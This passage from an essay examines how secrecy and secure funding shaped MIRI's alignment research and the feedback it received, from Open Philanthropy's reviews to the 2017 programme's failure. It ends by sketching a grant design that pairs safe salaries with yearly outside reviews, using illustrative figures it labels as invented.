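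Open Philanthropy also scrutinized MIRI less in public as its grants grew. In 2016 it expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. Instead, after only one year, it promised three more years of support, and its notice of the 2019 grant described no new technical review. Its committee may have examined the work privately, but the most detailed criticism MIRI is known to have received from a funder came with the smallest of Open Philanthropy's general-support grants.

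### How much feedback went missing

Abram Demski, who worked under the policy for years, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows the work significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also described a vague expectation that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", though he could not tell what.

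Demski was looking for public support at the time and planned to work more openly, so he had some reason to favour openness. He also couldn't compare the secret research with a public version of the same project. Still, he had done both secret and public research, unlike most people who argue about the policy.

Secrecy may also have limited criticism inside the institute. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she and others were told not to ask each other about their projects, because someone might have to reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people working on similar projects. Her account of MIRI is contested, and she left before the 2018 announcement. If the rule worked as she describes, researchers could get help from a colleague only when the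 executive saw the connection.

Outsiders responded to the policy in the comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, which linked to the announcement. One commenter, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, worried that it would duplicate results MIRI already had. Another thought the policy was very bad for building a research field but sensible for a group that wanted to concentrate.

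Two readers also offered technical criticism. One pointed out that MIRI used the word "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for changing the world to suit one's preferences, two activities that might have little in common. The other doubted that MIRI could find a much simpler alternative to neural networks, because any program that recognises cats has to contain a lot of detail about cats. These readers had only a few paragraphs to go on. With the code and proofs, they might have found more serious problems, or seen that their objections missed the point.

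A later project is a clearer case of criticism coming too late. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a small team that began in September 2022 and came to look for basic insights into idealised goal-directed thinking, with Soares as an occasional mentor. The team repeatedly took up a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after a few days to a few months. Kwa went part-time around March 2023, after realising that the project was not producing enough concrete problems. The team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had once worked at MIRI. He told them, among other things, that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for them to expect easy discoveries. Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard these criticisms earlier.

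The team had kept quiet because it feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development. Kwa later gave a rough estimate of 15% for the chance that this mindset was useful for building AI. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if they talked to lots of people without publishing. The overall risk that the mindset was useful and spread was therefore about 2% if the team was careful and 7.5% if it talked freely. He would earlier have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples both risks. Kwa came to think that the team had too little evidence for the fear and should have shared more. Soares replied that he had left decisions about sharing to one team member, Vivek Hebbar, though the others may not have understood this.

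All this happened while MIRI had enough money for several years of spending. But Kwa blamed the lack of feedback on the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. A team with a one-year grant might have looked for a critic earlier, or it might have spent its time writing progress reports. There is good evidence that the team lacked feedback, but much weaker evidence that secure salaries were the reason.

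### Were the outsiders right?

MIRI did receive one important criticism before it turned to secrecy. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers warned that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Half of that period has passed, and most people in the field now plan for the advisers' scenario. The leading AI systems are large neural networks trained by deep learning. The views of MIRI's own researchers have shifted in the same direction. MIRI (2024), a strategy update, reports that most of them answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when AI would reach a demanding standard of general ability. Their median answer was nine years, or about 2032, which is four years before the advisers' limit. The update also says that GPT-4 and its predecessor had made some people at MIRI more pessimistic, because dangerous AI now seemed possible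 with few or no new ideas.

The advisers seem to have been right about the conditions under which the theory would struggle, but another kind of research would not necessarily have done better. MIRI argued in 2018 that an advanced AI system built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems much more robust. If that is true, MIRI would also have failed if it had taken the advice and switched to the more popular approach of experimenting on neural networks.

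John Wentworth, a theorist who works outside MIRI, gives a general reason to distrust this sort of advice. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that ARC began with, and after a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue with each other. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Outsiders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it makes anyone safer. After this happens enough times, most of the field works on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

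Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation, which is that newcomers who look at a really hard problem see no way to start, turn back to an easier one within seconds, and justify the switch afterwards. He thinks people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc are less prone to this and should form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

On this view, ordinary feedback would have pushed MIRI towards whatever produced visible results. Open Philanthropy's advice leaned that way. It worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia or practical experience of machine learning, and in its 2016 review it described the case for staying close to such work as an intuition.

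But Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The selection effect he describes would also occur if the easy problems were the right ones, as he acknowledges. One critical reviewer of the post thought much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. His argument also does little to defend a group that is stuck. Alice is right to stop, and Wentworth wants funding to go to people making headway on the hard problems.

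The comments on Kwa's account contain a similar dispute about the history of biology. Kwa had pointed out that in the 1940s and 1950s people tried to work out the mechanism of heredity from first principles. John von Neumann deduced that hereditary information must be digital, so that errors could be corrected, but got no further. Researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. A commenter replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had reasoned in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be stable and must not repeat itself, and that his book guided the people who found the structure. Kwa eventually argued that a science is limited by theory early on and by experiment later. That seems right, but it leaves open how far along alignment research was in 2016.

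Wentworth's worry also applies much more to some criticism than to other criticism. Advice to work on something closer to machine learning may only reflect fashion. Shlegeris's point about easy discoveries doesn't, nor does the objection that a researcher is using one word for two things. Researchers can test such objections whether or not their subject is popular, but secrecy kept these out along with the rest.

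### Three years of private research

The programme MIRI began in 2017 is the best test of whether more feedback would have led to better decisions. It was the institute's largest focus for several years, and outsiders saw almost none of it.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The method works even if nobody understands the resulting network. MIRI wanted a foundation for machine learning that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start so that people could understand the system and aim it at a goal. It did not expect to match the speed of existing methods. The programme also included a search for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and experiments on alignment problems deeper than any yet turned into software.

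Engineers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language whose compiler checks that a program's parts fit together before it runs. MIRI told recruits that the work had clear feedback, since a researcher could see whether the code passed the check or whether there was a proof. Such feedback catches errors inside a project quickly, but it can't show that the project itself is a mistake.

In 2018 none of the leaders expected the programme to die soon, and some hoped it might eventually offer a way to approach all the basic problems of alignment. By December 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In April 2020 MIRI announced its largest grant to date, from Open Philanthropy. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

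Soares cited slow progress as part of the reason. He was unsure whether the problem was how they had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. His uncertainty suggests that outside reviewers could have helped, because someone who trusted the theory might have found the error in the execution, or the reverse.

The timing of MIRI's retreat from its 2017 programme also suggests that faster feedback led to the decision, though that feedback came from colleagues. When the pandemic closed MIRI's office in Berkeley, many of the researchers moved to rural areas and lived and worked in small groups. According to MIRI, this brought shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and more changes of direction. The retreat was the biggest of these changes.

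Critics outside the institute would have found it harder to persuade MIRI. Soares had guessed in 2018 that most of them would see no practical use in the work, so he would have learned little from their scepticism. When he gave up the programme, MIRI's research leaders were still pessimistic about most of the alternatives others favoured. Three years is also not long to spend on a new foundation for machine learning. If a critic had persuaded MIRI to stop at the end of 2018, MIRI would have saved at most two years of work on its largest programme, in a period when it spent $13.8 million on all its activities.

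Secure funding may even have made the failure easier to admit, since MIRI was not asking donors for money that winter. An institute that needed donations to pay its staff in January would have been tempted to report another year of steady progress.

Agent foundations had a very different history.

| | Agent foundations | The 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Time at MIRI | 2013 to 2024 | Main focus from 2017 to 2020, then on a smaller scale |
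| Publication | Many papers and posts | Almost no technical details |
| Outside criticism | Open Philanthropy's review, journal referees, public debate | Comments on a general description |
| Why the leaders gave up on it | Unlikely to give significant results in time | Too slow, for reasons they could not pin down |

MIRI's published agenda ran for eight years after a critical review, while its private programme lost its place after three years. This counts against the idea that MIRI would have changed course much sooner if it had published more. The comparison is rough, because MIRI's leaders had staked more on the newer, private programme and so had more reason to drop it when it disappointed them, and because the praise for logical induction arrived soon after the critical review.

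Publication made a large difference to everyone else. Researchers could go on using logical induction after the team lost its jobs in 2024, but they had very little of the 2017 programme to use and could not learn much from its failure. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach in the same vein was doomed, but the commenter thought the broad goals of agent foundations were indispensable to any serious work on alignment. People who could not see what MIRI had tried had no good way to tell which of its ideas to give up.

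### Paying for security and criticism together

A funder can provide both safe salaries and outside criticism. Suppose a funder has $5 million for a theory group. It could give the group $1 million a year for five years and have it report to nobody. Or it could spend part of the $5 million on a review at the end of each of the first four years. The reviewers could criticise anything, but nobody could cut salaries before year four.

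The first grant has a serious argument in its favor. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, argues that people who must regularly justify their existence to funders plan their work around the next justification and avoid ambitious projects. He thinks a version of this is doing huge damage to academic science. A review that can't affect salaries for three years should do less of this harm, but some researchers would probably start choosing problems that look good to reviewers as year four approached.

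Some invented numbers can illustrate what the second grant depends on. Suppose 40% of research programmes have a fatal flaw that an outsider could spot, and the group would take three years to find it alone, about as long as MIRI took. If each review has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw and persuading the group, it saves an average of 1.25 years on a flawed programme, or half a year across all programmes. But reviewers can also talk a group out of a good programme, which wastes the years that remain.

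| Quality of the reviews | Wasted years avoided | Good years lost | Net gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: 2% chance per review of ending a sound programme | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Less reliable: 10% chance | 0.50 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Good, but the group ignores four fifths of the advice | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Three reviewers who each spent 100 hours a year at $150 an hour would cost $180,000 over the four reviews, or a little under a fifth of a year's funding. Good reviews that the group takes seriously are worth about twice that, but unreliable reviews, or good ones that the group mostly ignores, are not worth paying for.

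Researchers may well ignore advice if ignoring it has no consequences. The possibility of cuts in year four is meant to motivate them, much as late rewards motivated people in the lemonade-stand experiment. The patron could also require the group to answer each review in writing. But Kwa's case suggests that specific enough criticism can persuade people on its own, since Shlegeris had no power over anyone's salary.

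Finding reviewers would be harder, because few people can judge both the theory and its relevance, as Open Philanthropy found in 2016. A funder could ask a mathematician whether the results are correct and new, and ask a machine-learning researcher which real systems might have the problem. At least one reviewer should start out sympathetic, or the group could dismiss all the criticism as prejudice. Reviewers could keep potentially dangerous results confidential, as they did with logical induction in 2016.

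The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project already combines some of these elements. It funds both theoretical and experimental work, including research that draws on complexity theory and game theory. Experts assess the proposals, which helps most at the start, when a group has a plan but few results to criticise. The institute has its own alignment researchers, who could review the funded theory every year at little extra cost. Grantees might find it hard to disagree with them, though, if they expected the same people to judge their next application.
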